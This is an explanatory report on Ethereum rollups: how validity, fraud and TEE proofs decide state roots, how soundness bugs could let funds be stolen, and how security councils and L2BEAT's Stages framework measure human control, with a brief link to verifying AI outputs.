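# Multiple provers, security councils and staged trust in blockchain rollups, and what they offer AI verification

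## What is a rollup, and how could a bug in its proof system cost users their money?

A rollup is a blockchain that runs its transactions outside Ethereum but posts the transaction data and results there. Ethereum is a public ledger maintained by thousands of computers that each re-run every transaction, which makes it hard to corrupt but slow and expensive to use. A rollup's users have their deposits held by a contract on Ethereum, which is a program that can hold money and pays it out by the rules in its code. In October 2022 the two largest rollups, Arbitrum and Optimism, charged fees around 95% below Ethereum's and held more than $3 billion of users' money, according to CoinDesk's *Ethereum's Layer 2 Rollups Reduce Costs, but the Risks Are Underappreciated* (2022). By 2024 there were almost 50 rollups, according to *Keynote* (2024) by Kiepuszewski, who founded L2BEAT, a website that tracks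 the risks of each one.

All of that money depends on a proof system, the software that decides whether the contract on Ethereum should accept a rollup's accounts. An undetected flaw in it could let an attacker empty the contract. Similar proofs can also support claims about an AI system, such as that a particular model produced a particular answer, and the software behind them can have the same kind of flaw.

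### One deposit and one withdrawal

Suppose Alice moves 10 ETH, Ethereum's own currency, onto a rollup and later withdraws 6. Ethereum's documentation describes the process in two guides, *Optimistic Rollups* and *Zero-knowledge rollups*. The process is much the same for both types until the last step.

1. Alice sends 10 ETH to the rollup's contract on Ethereum. The contract keeps the coins, and the rollup credits her address with 10 newly minted ETH, which are in effect claims on the locked ones.
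2. The rollup's operator, often a single company, puts Alice's transactions in order with everybody else's and executes them. She pays Bob 4 ETH.
3. The operator compresses a batch of transactions and posts the data on Ethereum. Anybody can download it and recompute the balances. Without this data nobody could show that the operator had made a mistake, and users could not prove what they own.
4. The operator also posts a new state root, a short cryptographic fingerprint of all balances and data on the rollup at that moment.
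5. Alice sends a withdrawal transaction on the rollup, which destroys her 6 ETH there and leaves a record of the request.
6. Once the contract on Ethereum has accepted a root that covers this record, she shows the contract that the record sits under the root, and the contract pays her 6 ETH.

The last step works because the root is the top of a Merkle tree. To build the tree, the operator hashes every account (a hash is a fixed-length digest that changes completely if the input changes at all), then repeatedly hashes the digests together in pairs until one remains. To show that a record is in the tree, Alice supplies only the neighbouring digests on the path to the root. In a binary tree with a million entries, that comes to 20 digests, or 640 bytes at the usual 32 bytes each.

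On Base, a large rollup started by the exchange Coinbase, a withdrawal takes three transactions: one on the rollup to start it, one on Ethereum to prove that the record exists, and one to collect the money after a waiting period. Anyone can send the last two for the user. Base's documentation estimates that a root usually takes only 20 to 60 minutes to appear on Ethereum, and that the waiting period makes up most of the remaining time.

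The contract on Ethereum never re-runs the rollup's transactions, which is why rollups are cheap. It checks that the withdrawal is included under an accepted root, and this check is small and well understood. The safety of every deposit therefore depends on how the contract decides that a root is right.

### How the contract decides on a root

With a validity proof, or ZK (zero-knowledge) proof, the operator must attach to each new root a short cryptographic proof that it follows correctly from the old one. Engineers first translate the rollup's rules into a large set of equations, called a circuit. For Alice's payment to Bob, the equations require that her account sits under the old root, that she signed, that she has at least 4 ETH, that her balance falls by 4 and that Bob's rises by 4. Each balance change produces an intermediate root, and the circuit repeats these steps for every transaction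 until it reaches the final root. A program called a prover then produces the proof. A verifier contract on Ethereum checks it, using about 500,000 gas, the unit in which Ethereum charges for computation. If the proof passes and its old root matches the one on record, the new root takes effect without waiting for objections.

Barring a break in the cryptography, a proof that passes shows only that some set of numbers satisfies the equations, and the equations may not capture the rollup's rules. If an engineer left out the equation that ties Bob's credit to Alice's debit, a proof that credits Bob with 4,000 ETH without a matching debit from Alice would pass, even though the verifier contract worked as designed. Some validity proofs also depend on public parameters from a one-time ceremony. Anyone who held all the secret randomness from the ceremony could forge proofs, but a single participant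 who destroys their share prevents this.

Writing a circuit by hand for a whole rollup is laborious, so teams can instead use a zkVM, a general-purpose system that produces validity proofs for ordinary programs. Engineers write the circuit once, for a simple processor, and can then prove any program that compiles for that processor. Until recently, zkVMs served applications such as rollups. zkSecurity's *Introducing zkvmBlast* reports that the Ethereum Foundation now wants to prove Ethereum's own blocks this way. However, a flaw in a popular zkVM affects every system built on it.

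With fraud proofs, also called optimistic proofs, the operator posts a root and a sum of money as a bond, but no proof. The root stands unless somebody shows it to be wrong within the challenge period, which traditionally lasts about seven days. Anybody who recomputes the batch and gets a different root can open a dispute. Re-running the whole batch on Ethereum would cost too much, so many systems make the two parties narrow the dispute first. The operator splits the computation into two halves, the challenger picks the half it disputes, and they repeat this until a single instruction remains. For a computation of a trillion steps, that takes about 40 rounds, since 2^40 is roughly 1.1 trillion. The contract then executes that one instruction to determine who was wrong. A dishonest operator forfeits the bond. Part of it goes to the challenger, and the contract destroys the rest so that two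 colluding parties cannot stage a dispute for free.

One honest watcher is enough in principle, but that watcher must be online, have permission to object and be able to pay for the dispute. Base gives the need for funding as a reason for abandoning its purely challenge-based design in 2026, because a false root can become final if challengers cannot fund every dispute. StarkWare, which has an interest in the comparison because it sells validity proofs, points out that challenge-based systems presume a root correct until somebody proves otherwise.

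A third kind of evidence comes from a TEE (trusted execution environment), hardware that runs code in isolation and signs a statement of what it ran. On Base, an isolated machine in Amazon's cloud re-executes a stretch of blocks and signs the resulting root with a key that never leaves the machine, and the contracts on Ethereum keep a list of the signers they accept. The signature is evidence, beyond the operator's word, that a particular program produced the root, but it is not a mathematical proof. Kiepuszewski warned that with SGX, Intel's version of the technology, Intel could submit its own proof and take the funds without anyone really noticing. A TEE that runs a faulty program will also sign the faulty result. Even so, most withdrawals from Base rest on a single proof, commonly the TEE's, because a ZK proof costs more to generate. Anyone can still use a ZK proof to overturn a bad TEE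 claim.

### A stolen deposit and a frozen one

All three mechanisms can fail in two ways. A soundness failure is a flaw that lets a false statement pass as proved. A liveness failure is a flaw or refusal that stops true statements from being proved or accepted. A proof system is complete if it can prove every true statement, so incompleteness can cause a liveness failure.

| Mechanism | How a false root could pass | How a true root could get stuck |
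|---|---|---|
| Validity proof | The circuit lacks an equation, the verifier contract skips a check, or somebody kept the secrets from the ceremony | The prover crashes, or cannot handle an unusual but legal transaction |
| Fraud proof | Nobody objects in time, or a bug in the dispute rules hands victory to the wrong party | Baseless challenges hold it up |
| TEE attestation | Somebody obtains the signing key, the manufacturer signs a lie, or the program inside has a bug | The hardware, or the cloud service that hosts it, goes down |

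The costs differ greatly. Suppose the contract on Ethereum holds 1,000 ETH for a few hundred users, including Alice, and an attacker called Mallory has found the missing equation. She copies the rollup's accounts and adds one false record, a withdrawal of 1,000 ETH to her own address. She computes the root of these accounts and uses the flaw to produce a proof for it. The contract checks the proof and accepts the root. Mallory then shows that her withdrawal is included under that root, and the contract pays her everything it holds. The rollup still lists the 6 ETH that Alice was about to withdraw, but the contract has no ETH left to pay her. L2BEAT, quoted by Blockworks, explains that this check matters most because without it operators could "mint coins out of thin air".

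Suppose instead that the circuit is sound but the prover fails on one odd transaction in the batch. Without a proof, the contract accepts no new root, so Alice's withdrawal has to wait, along with everybody else's. The 1,000 ETH stay where they are, and payments resume when the engineers have repaired the prover. If the repair takes three weeks, users get their money three weeks late but lose none of it.

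A freeze can still hurt Alice, who may need the money to repay a loan, and one that nobody can repair leaves her as poor as a theft would. Some stoppages are short, such as the roughly two hours one day in June 2026 when Base produced no blocks, according to The Block's *Base delays Beryl hard fork over B20 registry timing issue*. But the operators of dYdX, an early trading rollup, shut it down permanently. Its users could still withdraw their money without the operators' help, though Kiepuszewski says that many of them never did.

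Preventing one of the two failures can also make the other more likely. A contract could prevent theft by rejecting every root, or prevent freezes by accepting every root, but either rule would cause the other failure. Safeguards that make it harder for a false root to pass tend to add ways for a true one to get stuck.

### Why testing and audits leave a risk

Rollup teams test their code heavily and pay outsiders to audit it. Soundness flaws are unusually good at surviving both.

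Part of the reason is the size of the code. In his October 2022 slides *Hardening rollups with multi-proofs*, Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin put the PSE ZK-EVM circuits at 34,469 lines and predicted that such code would not be free of bugs "for a long long time". If every thousand lines had an independent 2% chance of hiding a flaw that lets a false statement through, 34 such blocks would have about an even chance of containing at least one (1 − 0.98^34 ≈ 0.50). The 2% is only an illustration, since nobody knows the real rate. zkVMs have not made the code much smaller. a16z crypto's *Getting the bugs out of SNARKs* puts Jolt, the firm's own zkVM, at up to 34,000 lines and describes today's zkVM toolchains as "almost certainly full of bugs". It says it is quite possible that in five years nobody will have strong confidence in any fast zkVM.

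A second reason is that ordinary use hardly tests soundness. The prover that a team ships computes correct results, so it never tries to prove a false statement. A rollup can run for three years, produce a thousand proofs of true statements, and still provide almost no evidence about what would happen if someone submitted a proof of a false one. To find the missing equation, somebody has to write a dishonest prover, and few people have the skill. Dedicated testing tools help somewhat. The auditing firm zkSecurity tested several zkVMs and found bugs in the part that executes programs, but none of them led to an accepted proof of a wrong result. This is somewhat reassuring, but running a zkVM's own software on many inputs is a weaker test than a determined attack.

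A soundness bug also has no visible effect until someone exploits it, and the first sign may be an empty contract. People notice a liveness bug within hours, because withdrawals stop.

Audits cannot rule out bugs either. Harry Kalodner, who co-founded the company behind Arbitrum, told CoinDesk that after many rounds of audits he was quite convinced his code was secure, but that one can still "never be 100% confident". An audit also covers only the code as it stood at the time, and later upgrades can introduce new bugs. A faulty upgrade to Nomad, a bridge between blockchains, allowed a theft of nearly $200 million in August 2022. Upgrades can also follow one another quickly, and Base scheduled its second big upgrade of 2026 for only four weeks after its first.

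The most ambitious remedy is formal verification, in which engineers prove mathematically that code matches its specification. The Ethereum Foundation has a project that aims to produce bug-free zkVMs by 2027. On the foundation's blog, Kadianakis (2025), in *Shipping an L1 zkEVM #2*, announced that provers had become fast enough to keep up with Ethereum and named security as the next phase.

### Training wheels

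Rollup teams launched without waiting for bug-free code, but kept a way to overrule the proof system. This was usually a multisig, a contract that acts when a set number of key holders sign, say three out of five. If the key holders can post a state root themselves or replace the rollup's contracts, they can block Mallory's root or get Alice's withdrawal moving again. They can also steal everyone's money, and so can a thief who gets enough of their keys. Kiepuszewski told CoinDesk in 2022 that users would like contracts nobody can change, because an upgrade may be malicious or buggy, but want an immediate upgrade when somebody discovers a bug.

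The name for these arrangements, "training wheels", came from the rollup teams. As Optimism prepared to open a preliminary network in January 2021, it warned of outages and bugs and kept the upgrade keys at first, according to The Block's *Ethereum's Layer 2 scaling solution Optimism plans to release its preliminary mainnet* (2021). Its announcement, quoted by BeInCrypto, spoke of "launching first with training wheels" and taking them off later. Buterin used the phrase in his slides of October 2022 and popularized it the following month with *Proposed milestones for rollups taking off training wheels* (2022). He observed that almost every rollup had launched on immature technology with some kind of multisig that could force an outcome if the code had bugs. He did not object to that, and wanted rollups to remove the training wheels only when they were ready. But he suspected that teams had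 reason to keep quiet about them, and he proposed a common way to describe how much each rollup still relied on people.

Some rollups at the time relied almost entirely on people to protect users' money. Arbitrum accepted fraud proofs only from hand-picked operators, and Optimism, with $2 billion in its contract, had no working proof system. Optimism's *Permissionless Fault Proofs and Stage 1 Arrive to the OP Stack* (2024) announced that June that fraud proofs were open to everyone, nearly three and a half years after the first launch. In November, Kiepuszewski complained that most Ethereum scaling networks still had no proof system, and compared the industry to an adult who still rides with training wheels.

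Rollup teams and their critics have since developed four safeguards that go beyond a small private multisig. A security council is a group of named key holders, many from outside the company, who can override or upgrade a rollup's contracts if enough of them sign. Delays on withdrawals and upgrades give people time to catch a false root, or to leave before new code takes effect. A multi-prover system uses the verdicts of two or more different proof systems to decide whether to accept a state root, so a bug in one doesn't necessarily make the whole system fail. L2BEAT's *Stages Framework*, a public scale introduced in June 2023, grades each rollup from Stage 0 to Stage 2 by how far code has replaced human control.

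## How does the three-stage scale measure human control over a rollup?

The three-stage scale assumes that a rollup's code works as intended and grades the rollup by what the people who hold its keys could do to users' money. Buterin proposed the stages in 2022, and the current specification is L2BEAT's *The Stages Framework*. L2BEAT has revised it several times since 2023, partly because some rollups met the written requirements even though a few people could still take or freeze the deposits.

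### The 2022 proposal and today's rules

In *Proposed milestones for rollups taking off training wheels*, Buterin required little of a Stage 0 rollup. It had to post all its transactions on Ethereum and offer software that let anyone recompute its accounts and alerted them if a posted root did not match. Users also had to be able to send transactions or withdraw without the operator's cooperation, so that the operator could cheat them only by posting a false root. The rollup did not need a proof system, and a multisig could post the roots.

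At Stage 1, a running proof system had to decide in practice which roots the contract accepted. A security council could override it in case of bugs, but the council needed at least eight members, and at least 75% of them had to sign. Enough members to block a quorum had to come from outside the organisation that ran the rollup, which means three people in a council that needs six signatures out of eight. Upgrades made any other way had to wait at least seven days, or the length of the longest possible dispute if that was greater, so that nobody could use an upgrade to win a dispute in progress.

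At Stage 2, if the code had no bugs, no group could post a root that differed from the code's output, even if its members all agreed. Buterin still let a council step in when a bug was undeniable, such as when two independent proof systems disagreed, one proof system accepted two different roots for the same data, or a prover had produced no valid proof for seven days. Ordinary upgrades had to wait 30 days.

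L2BEAT kept this outline but moved or tightened much of its content. The table's last column combines L2BEAT's specification with changes it announced in February and April 2026.

| Subject | 2022 proposal | L2BEAT's rules now |
|---|---|---|
| **Stage 0:** name | Calls itself a rollup | Same |
| Data and software | All transactions on Ethereum; software that recomputes the state | State roots and enough data to rebuild the state on Ethereum; software with visible source code |
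| Proof system | None required | Required; with fraud proofs, at least 5 outsiders can challenge |
| Exit without the operator | Required | Not a Stage 0 item; falls under the Stage 1 rule on withdrawals |
| **Stage 1:** proof system | Must decide which roots count | Already required at Stage 0 |
| Council | At least 8 members and a 75% threshold; a blocking minority of outsiders | At least 8 members and a 75% threshold; diverse members with public names or pseudonyms |
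| Blocking or forging a withdrawal | No general rule | Bugs aside, possible only by compromising at least 75% of the council |
| Upgrades by anyone else | Delay of 7 days or the longest dispute | Exit window of at least 7 days |
| Challenge period | No separate minimum | At least 5 days |
| Outside checks on the proof system | None | Published prover code; verifiers and programs that anyone can rebuild; no badly rated ceremony |
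| **Stage 2:** challengers | No separate rule | Anyone can submit a fraud proof |
| Council | Acts only on undeniable bugs, including a stuck prover | Acts only on bugs that the contracts detect |
| Upgrades | Delay of at least 30 days | At least 30 days to exit; instant fixes for detected bugs |

Under the 2022 proposal, a rollup without a proof system could be Stage 0, but today it gets no stage. The guarantee that users can leave without the operator's help has moved from Stage 0 to Stage 1.

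L2BEAT also checks who holds a council's keys. It counts an organisation with several keys as one member, and recalculates the threshold as the smallest number of separate members that can gather the required signatures. For example, a council with 12 keys and a threshold of nine meets the 75% standard if each key has a different holder. If one company holds four of the keys, the council has only nine members, and that company needs just five of the others to reach nine signatures. The recalculated threshold is six out of nine, or 67%, so the council fails.

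L2BEAT cut the minimum challenge period for Stage 1 rollups from seven days to five in April 2026 (*Stage 1 update*), because it no longer expects them to withstand an attack by a majority of Ethereum's validators. Stage 2 keeps the seven-day minimum.

### The 75% rule

Since 31 July 2025, Stage 1 has required that, apart from bugs, the only way to block a withdrawal indefinitely or push through a false one is to compromise at least 75% of the security council. L2BEAT chose that threshold for councils in 2023 to leave about half of the power with the proof system.

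L2BEAT's *Stages update* illustrated a gap in the older rules in January 2025 with a possible attack on OP Mainnet, Optimism's main rollup. Anyone could submit fraud proofs there, but a multisig of the Optimism Foundation could switch that system off in an emergency, leaving only the foundation able to post and challenge roots. L2BEAT had accepted this at Stage 1 in June 2024 because the council could still cancel a false root during the challenge period. But cancelling a root took ten of the council's 13 signatures, so four members could prevent it by doing nothing. The foundation could therefore have switched to the restricted mode, bribed four members to stay idle, posted a false root, waited seven days and emptied the contract. With a threshold of 13 out of 13, a single bribe would have been enough. A high threshold makes it harder for an attacker to get the council's approval, but it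 also makes it easier to block the council from acting to protect users.

ZKsync Era had the same weakness to freezing. Its administrator could install a filter that blocked transactions by sender, recipient or amount. The council or a vote of token holders could in principle remove the filter, but a passive minority could prevent this.

To meet the new principle, a rollup with fraud proofs can now restrict challenges to a hand-picked list only if the list includes the council's members. Anyone outside the council who can pause the rollup must lose that power automatically after a time, with a cooldown before the next pause. Users also need a way around an operator who ignores them. One option is the forced transaction, which a user sends through Ethereum and the operator cannot leave out. Another is to let a small part of the council, under 25%, force the ignored transactions through. Letting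 anyone post state roots is not enough, because L2BEAT assumes that at least one willing participant will always be online, but not that this participant will include everybody's transactions.

Because of the scale, six rollups had to change their working code: Base, OP Mainnet, Unichain, Ink, Scroll and Kinto. L2BEAT announced on 6 August 2025 that all six had done so, according to Bankless' *Keeping L2s Honest*.

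However, the rule covers only the people who run the rollup. dYdX counted as Stage 1 because its operators could not block withdrawals. But it supported only one token, the dollar-backed USDC, and USDC's issuer, Circle, could in practice have blocked any user's withdrawal. Kinto admitted only users who passed identity checks, and a third-party bridge controlled most of its tokens. L2BEAT decided that such chains could still reach Stage 1, reasoning that users accept those risks when they choose the token or application. It also proposed to mark them visually as special-purpose chains.

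### Which projects get a stage at all

In December 2024, about 70 networks related to rollups kept their transaction data outside Ethereum. Together with the rollups, they held over $50 billion. Most still had no proof system, and only six had a council that met L2BEAT's standard, according to Bankless. Kiepuszewski called the data arrangements of most non-rollup networks "abysmal".

L2BEAT responded with a recategorisation that took effect in June 2025. It made a proof system a condition of entry and moved the requirement for five outside challengers from Stage 1 to Stage 0. Of the 136 projects L2BEAT reviewed, 26 (19%) kept their status. By August, eight were at Stage 1: Arbitrum One, Starknet and the six that had just upgraded.

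In April, before the change, CryptoSlate's *Base becomes 10th L2 network to reach at least Stage 1 decentralization* reported that Base was the tenth of 62 rollups to reach at least Stage 1. After June, eight of 26 were at that level. The two lists do not match exactly, but the share rose because the list was shorter, not because more rollups had matured. The recategorisation gave users a more accurate picture, though it could make their money safer only if teams added proof systems to get back on the list.

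### Proof systems that outsiders can rebuild

A contract that checks validity proofs identifies the rollup's rules only by a short key or hash, which stands for the circuit or for the program that a zkVM runs. Nobody can recover the rules from that key or hash. If a team published one program but deployed the hash of another that has an extra line crediting the team's own account, outsiders who read the published version would find nothing wrong.

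Under L2BEAT's *New Stage 1 requirements for L2 proving systems*, announced in February 2026, a rollup's team must publish the source code of every verifier the rollup uses, with working instructions for turning it into the contract on Ethereum. An outsider can then follow the instructions and compare the result with the deployed contract, including its key. The requirement also covers the verifiers that combine many proofs into one and the programs that a zkVM runs. For fraud proofs, it covers the program that settles disputes, because the contract on Ethereum stores a hash of that program's starting state.

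Stage 1 rollups must also publish the source code of their provers, so that users can produce proofs themselves if the team's prover goes down. They must not rely on a one-time ceremony that L2BEAT rates red.

To L2BEAT's knowledge, all projects had already published their provers, but three (Facet V1, Zircuit and Loopring) depended on red ceremonies. Lighter, the fifth-largest rollup in late October 2026 with $1.09 billion, failed the reproducibility test because it had not published the source code of one of its verifiers.

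In a 2022 reply to Buterin, Jesse Pollak of Coinbase had similarly suggested that third parties should be able to review the proof mechanism. The new rules make such a review meaningful, because reviewers know they are reading the code that secures the funds. But the rules do not require that anyone competent has read it, and a verifier can be reproducible even if it is missing an equation.

### A council that never acts

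The 75% rule lets a rollup use a small part of its council as a routine component, for instance as a backup operator or as the only challenger. L2BEAT considered banning this in January 2025 but dropped the idea after discussions with the industry. Over the following months, it saw more teams reach Stage 1 this way and less interest in better proof systems or forced transactions. In late 2025, L2BEAT's *Stage 1 requirements update* therefore proposed a "walkaway test", under which the 75% rule would have to hold even if the council were permanently inactive.

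Starknet, StarkWare's rollup, was L2BEAT's main example. Either the operator's own account or any three members of the 12-person council may submit new state roots and their proofs, though in practice the operator does it. In theory, withdrawals stop only if ten of the 12 members refuse to help, which is 83% of the council and satisfies the rule.

L2BEAT doubted that the backup would work. Running a prover takes heavy infrastructure and coordination, and it was unclear whether council members could do it in time. The operator could also keep a user's transaction out by submitting its own update just before the council's. Nobody had specified how a censored user was supposed to contact the council. These doubts undermine the count of ten, which assumes that any three willing members can operate the backup. L2BEAT preferred forced transactions, together with a rule that opens proving to everyone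 if the operator fails.

Kinto, which had lost its Stage 1 status by then, had relied on its council to prevent theft. A false root could pass only if none of the council's eight members disputed it. L2BEAT would have preferred to let anyone challenge, but acknowledged that this was hard for a small chain. Kinto ran an older version of Arbitrum's dispute software, which is vulnerable to severe delay attacks if anyone can challenge. The newer version, BoLD, requires such large bonds that Offchain Labs, the company behind Arbitrum, discourages smaller chains from using it.

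Scroll's problem was that a small multisig could pause the chain indefinitely and only a council majority could lift the pause, so a minority could have kept everyone's money frozen by not acting. Scroll solved this by letting a minority of the council lift the pause. L2BEAT pointed out that a pause could instead expire on its own, as it does on Base, OP Mainnet and Ink. Those three and Arbitrum One already passed the proposed test.

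*Feedback and Counterproposal on L2Beat's Stage 1 Requirements Proposed Update*, which appeared under L2BEAT's post and on Starknet's community forum, proposed leaving Stage 1 unchanged. It argued that a Stage 1 rollup should be recoverable with an honest council's help, and that survival without any governance belongs to Stage 2. The new Stage 2 would have required forced transactions with a fixed maximum delay, and several operators sharing the job of ordering transactions. Today's Stage 2 requirements, such as the long exit window, would have moved to a new Stage 3.

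The counterproposal rested partly on speed. Forced transactions are slow, and some lending markets can sell off a borrower's collateral within seconds, so a censored borrower needs an honest operator at once. This is a good argument for sharing the job of ordering transactions, but Stage 1 tests whether users can eventually get their money out, and a slow exit is enough for that. The counterproposal also objected that the walkaway test would leave upgrade powers as the only difference between Stages 1 and 2, which L2BEAT had acknowledged. It did not address the doubt about whether three council members could run Starknet's prover.

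L2BEAT planned a six-month grace period if the community welcomed the test, but the test does not appear to have come into force. The index of L2BEAT's *Methodology & Framework* forum shows one reply to the proposal, from 22 December 2025, and no later activity through October 2026. The February 2026 requirements exempt some rollups from publishing their prover's code if a minority of the council does the proving, which is the kind of arrangement the test would have banned. Starknet also still held Stage 1 in November 2026.

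The forum index also lists a newer thread, "Ossification (announcement and call for feedback)", whose latest reply came on 7 October 2026. In blockchain jargon, a contract ossifies once nobody can change it.

### How many rollups are at each stage

In late October 2026, L2BEAT counted 22 rollups securing a total of $30.94 billion. Six are at Stage 1: Base, Arbitrum One, OP Mainnet, Ink, Starknet and Unichain. In April, L2BEAT named all of these except Starknet as the optimistic rollups at that stage. Eco's *Best Ethereum L2s in 2026* (2026), a vendor's guide, gives Starknet's stage as of 4 November and puts Linea, ZKsync Era and Scroll at Stage 0. Stage 1 had eight rollups in August 2025, but Kinto and Scroll have since dropped out.

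| | Rollups | Value secured | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 | Base, Arbitrum One, OP Mainnet, Ink, Starknet, Unichain | $27.6 billion | 89% |
| Stage 0 | Linea, ZKsync Era, Scroll | $0.6 billion | 2% |
| The other 13 projects on L2BEAT's list | Mostly Mantle and Lighter by value | $2.6 billion | 9% |

None of the nine graded rollups has reached Stage 2. Base has made it the next goal and notes that Stage 2 requires contracts that can detect and handle bugs. This is difficult with a single proof system because there is usually no other result to compare its output with. Base plans to use its combination of TEE and ZK proofs to do this.

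The grades involve some judgement. In January 2025, L2BEAT promised to strictly enforce a seven-day challenge period. In April 2026, it disclosed that Arbitrum One's period was six days and eight hours, because the chain's developers had assumed that Ethereum produces a block every 13 seconds, when it now produces one every 12. L2BEAT left Arbitrum One at Stage 1 while it discussed a lower minimum, and the chain became compliant when the minimum was cut to five days.

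### What the grade leaves out

The most serious limitation, which L2BEAT itself acknowledges, is that the stages measure decentralisation and not security. L2BEAT's *The Stages Framework* (2025) warns that a team could easily deploy a very unsafe Stage 2 rollup, for instance with an experimental proof system or contracts that nobody had audited properly. Mallory from the earlier example could exploit the missing equation in such a rollup, and the council would have no power to stop her unless the contracts themselves detected the bug.

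L2BEAT argues that decentralisation can still indicate security if teams give up control only when they consider a bug less likely than a dishonest or hacked council. A careful team's move to Stage 2 is then a sign of its confidence in the code, though a team that wants the marketing benefit can make the same move. L2BEAT is researching a separate framework for the risk of bugs, but has not worked out how to assess the quality of audits across many projects.

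A single line of stages also hides differences between rollups. Before the scale launched, L2BEAT acknowledged in *Rollup maturity ranking proposal* that any such ranking is linear, while the subject has many sides. Another early participant in the discussion suggested a points system that would give teams credit for extras such as a good preview of upcoming upgrades. L2BEAT chose the simpler scale, which ordinary users can remember.

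The proposal for an *Ethereum Settlement Score (ESS)* makes a different complaint, that L2BEAT's ratings describe theoretical properties and not how people actually hold their assets. L2BEAT's own figures support this. Of the $27.6 billion on the six Stage 1 rollups, only about $7.5 billion, or 27%, sits in the rollups' own contracts on Ethereum. The rest consists of tokens issued directly on the rollups or brought in through other companies' bridges. The 75% rule does not restrain those issuers or bridge operators. L2BEAT's *Stages update proposal* would have made this limit explicit by grading only the rollup's channel for messages to Ethereum and rating the contracts that hold tokens separately.

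Even a bug-free Stage 2 rollup can shut down or censor its users after 30 days' notice. Tom Lehman, co-founder of the rollup Facet, objects to this in *Beyond Stage 2*. He estimates that one withdrawal costs $30 when Ethereum is busy, so three million users with ten assets each would pay $900 million to escape a hostile upgrade. The attacker would pay only a small fee to start the upgrade, and could then demand a ransom slightly below the users' cost of leaving. On Lehman's assumptions, the 30 million withdrawals would also fill every Ethereum block for about two weeks. These estimates assume that every user withdraws everything. If only a tenth of them left, they would pay $90 million, still far more than the attacker.

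Some users could not leave in time, however much they paid. Lehman calculates that if a contract releases someone's tokens once a week, the 30-day window shrinks to about 23 days, and with quarterly releases it may disappear. Tokens issued on the rollup have no counterpart on Ethereum to withdraw.

Operators do use such powers. In March 2024, Blast blocked three addresses from using forced transactions to keep them from withdrawing stolen funds. Linea halted its whole chain that June after a theft from an exchange, and in January 2025 Soneium blocked trading in a token that may have infringed a trademark. None of these operators had to give 30 days' notice. Stage 2 would have required Blast to do so before changing its rules, which would have given the thieves, like other users, time to withdraw.

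Lehman's remedy is an "unstoppable" rollup, which no small group can halt or censor, and he describes three ways to build one. The first is to make the rollup's contracts on Ethereum unchangeable, so users who want an improved version must withdraw and deposit again. A "sovereign" rollup does without such contracts for its core rules, so its community has to agree on each upgrade. A "native" rollup relies on Ethereum itself to check its results. Its users could leave their money in place during upgrades, but Ethereum's protocol would have to change a great deal first. Lehman accepts that the drawbacks may outweigh the benefits for many uses. One drawback of unchangeable contracts is that nobody can fix a bug in them, and Facet V1 was among the three projects whose ceremonies fell short of L2BEAT's standard.

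## Who can override the proofs, and when does that make users safer?

A security council can protect users from a faulty proof system, but it can also steal their funds, so users gain from having one only if a flaw in the proofs is more likely than a failure of the council. Their safety also depends on how many members an attacker would have to win over, and whether those members would have to sign something or just not take part.

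### Two councils and what they can do

The councils of Arbitrum One and OP Mainnet both meet L2BEAT's standard for Stage 1 but have different powers, as L2BEAT's *Security Councils in Practice* described in July 2026.

| | Arbitrum One | OP Mainnet |
|---|---|---|
| Signatures needed | 9 of 12 | 10 of 13 |
| Members who can block action by refusing | 4 | 4 |
| Terms | One year, in two groups of six | One year, in two staggered groups |
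| Immediate upgrades | Council alone | Council and Optimism Foundation together |
| Pausing the chain | Council alone | Council alone; the foundation can also pause, for up to six months |
| Ordinary upgrades | Token holders vote, and the council can veto | Token holders vote, and the council is expected to carry out the result |

The Arbitrum DAO, made up of holders of the chain's ARB token who vote on its rules, elects the members of Arbitrum's Security Council, and anyone can stand. According to *Arbitrum Security Council Recommendations*, each token can back one candidate during a week of nominations, and if there are more than six candidates, each needs the support of at least 0.2% of the tokens that can vote. The Arbitrum Foundation then has two weeks to check the candidates and remove any who fail. The foundation's *31st GRC Call* lists the winners of the September 2025 election as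 zachxbt, Griff Green, Emiliano Bonassi, gzeon, Gauntlet and Immunefi. Two of these are pseudonyms, which L2BEAT's rules allow, and two are companies. On OP Mainnet, candidates nominate themselves and need approval from at least eight of the 100 largest delegates, who vote on behalf of other token holders.

Token holders' votes have more force on Arbitrum than on OP Mainnet. On Arbitrum, an upgrade that token holders pass takes effect through the contracts unless nine council members veto it, so four absent members are enough to prevent a veto. L2BEAT regards this as a strength, because token holders need to elect only a minority of the council to stop the company behind the chain from using the council to block them. However, the same rule helps anyone who buys enough tokens to pass a harmful upgrade. On OP Mainnet, no contract enforces token holders' decisions. Even the result of a council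 election takes effect only if the sitting members sign the change that hands over their keys.

Public names are supposed to make members accountable, and spreading members across countries protects the council from any single court. Kiepuszewski gives two examples of what can go wrong otherwise. Multichain, a bridge between blockchains, claimed to be decentralised, but outsiders could not verify this, and the claim turned out to be false when its users lost a great deal of money. Oasis, an application on Ethereum, had to use its multisig to extract funds after a British court became involved. Kiepuszewski argues that no court order could have reached every member of a properly dispersed council.

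Security council members who check everything themselves take longer to act. L2BEAT reports that almost all of Arbitrum's council members are technically skilled and run their own software to examine proposals, and that a council action takes at least 24 hours on average. The Arbitrum Foundation's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2025) describes an emergency upgrade that the council completed in October 2025, about two hours after the foundation alerted it. The foundation's *Security Council Emergency Action* (24 May 2026) describes another that took more than 66 hours. No funds were at risk in either case, so neither is a good test of how fast the council could respond to a theft.

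In a forum discussion of Optimism's *Security Council*, a delegate worried that a high threshold would delay urgent fixes, and thought that requiring six of eight members would be less of a constraint than requiring nine of 12. If each member is unreachable 10% of the time, independently of the others, the larger council would have too few members to act 2.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for the smaller one. But the delegate was also thinking of time zones, and members in the same time zone sleep at the same hours, so their absences are not independent.

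Some councils have no elections. Celo's council of eight has no fixed rotation, and Taiko's team chose all nine members of its council, including some of its own employees. Scroll's team picked the 12 members of its council, though L2BEAT describes them as independent and highly technical. They often found mistakes in the team's instructions, and once found a permission error that the team had to correct. The council was also formally responsible for protecting users from abuse, but when the team raised two fee settings over six days through a separate multisig, users overpaid. Nobody had given the council the means to monitor those settings. The team later dissolved the council. L2BEAT thought token holders should have voted on the dissolution, with at least 30 days' notice.

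### Why the threshold is 75%

In December 2023, L2BEAT intended a 75% threshold to leave about half of the power with the proof system. This can be checked by treating the proof system as an extra voter with several votes. For a council of eight members with one vote each, a threshold of six is equivalent to giving the proof system three votes and requiring a majority of the 11. Six members can overrule the proof system, but five cannot, because the other three members and the proof system together have six votes. If the proof system had only one vote, five members, a simple majority of the council, could overrule it. If it had seven, all eight members would have to agree. Three votes is a little under half of seven. Under OP Mainnet's threshold of ten out of 13, the proof system has the equivalent of six votes, exactly half of the 12 that would require all 13 members to agree.

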